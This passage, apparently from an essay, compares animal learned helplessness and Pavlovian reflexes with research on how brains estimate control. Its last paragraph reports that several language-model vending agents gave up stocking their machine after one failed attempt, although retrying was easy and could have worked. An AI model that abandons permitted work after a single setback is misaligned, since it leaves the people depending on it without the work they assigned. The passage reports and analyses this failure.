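A reflex can also be the wrong action. Dorfman and Gershman describe an experiment in which a cup of food moved away from newborn chicks as they approached. The chicks could get the food only by walking away from it, but they struggled to learn this because they kept moving towards the cup. In research on "learned helplessness", animals that could not escape electric shocks later failed to learn to escape when they could. An animal that stops trying gets no evidence that escape has become possible.

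Low control may make a person rash or timid, depending on which reflex the person relies on. *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* notes that cues associated with punishment make animals hold back, sometimes even when acting would bring a better result. Dorfman and Gershman tested only rewards, but they expect low control to strengthen this tendency to hold back also.

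Their explanation also depends on how the brain estimates control. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* criticises their measure because it varies noticeably even when the true level of control stays the same. It also calls for more work to separate controllability from predictability, which can be very different, as in the steady lamp example.

The comparison with language models is loose, since none of these studies shows that an agent weighs two predictors in this way. Still, several vending agents made a mistake like that of the helpless animals. After one failed attempt to stock the machine, they stopped trying, even though it could still have worked. Trying again the next day would have been easy and would have shown whether they had lost control or the delivery was just late.
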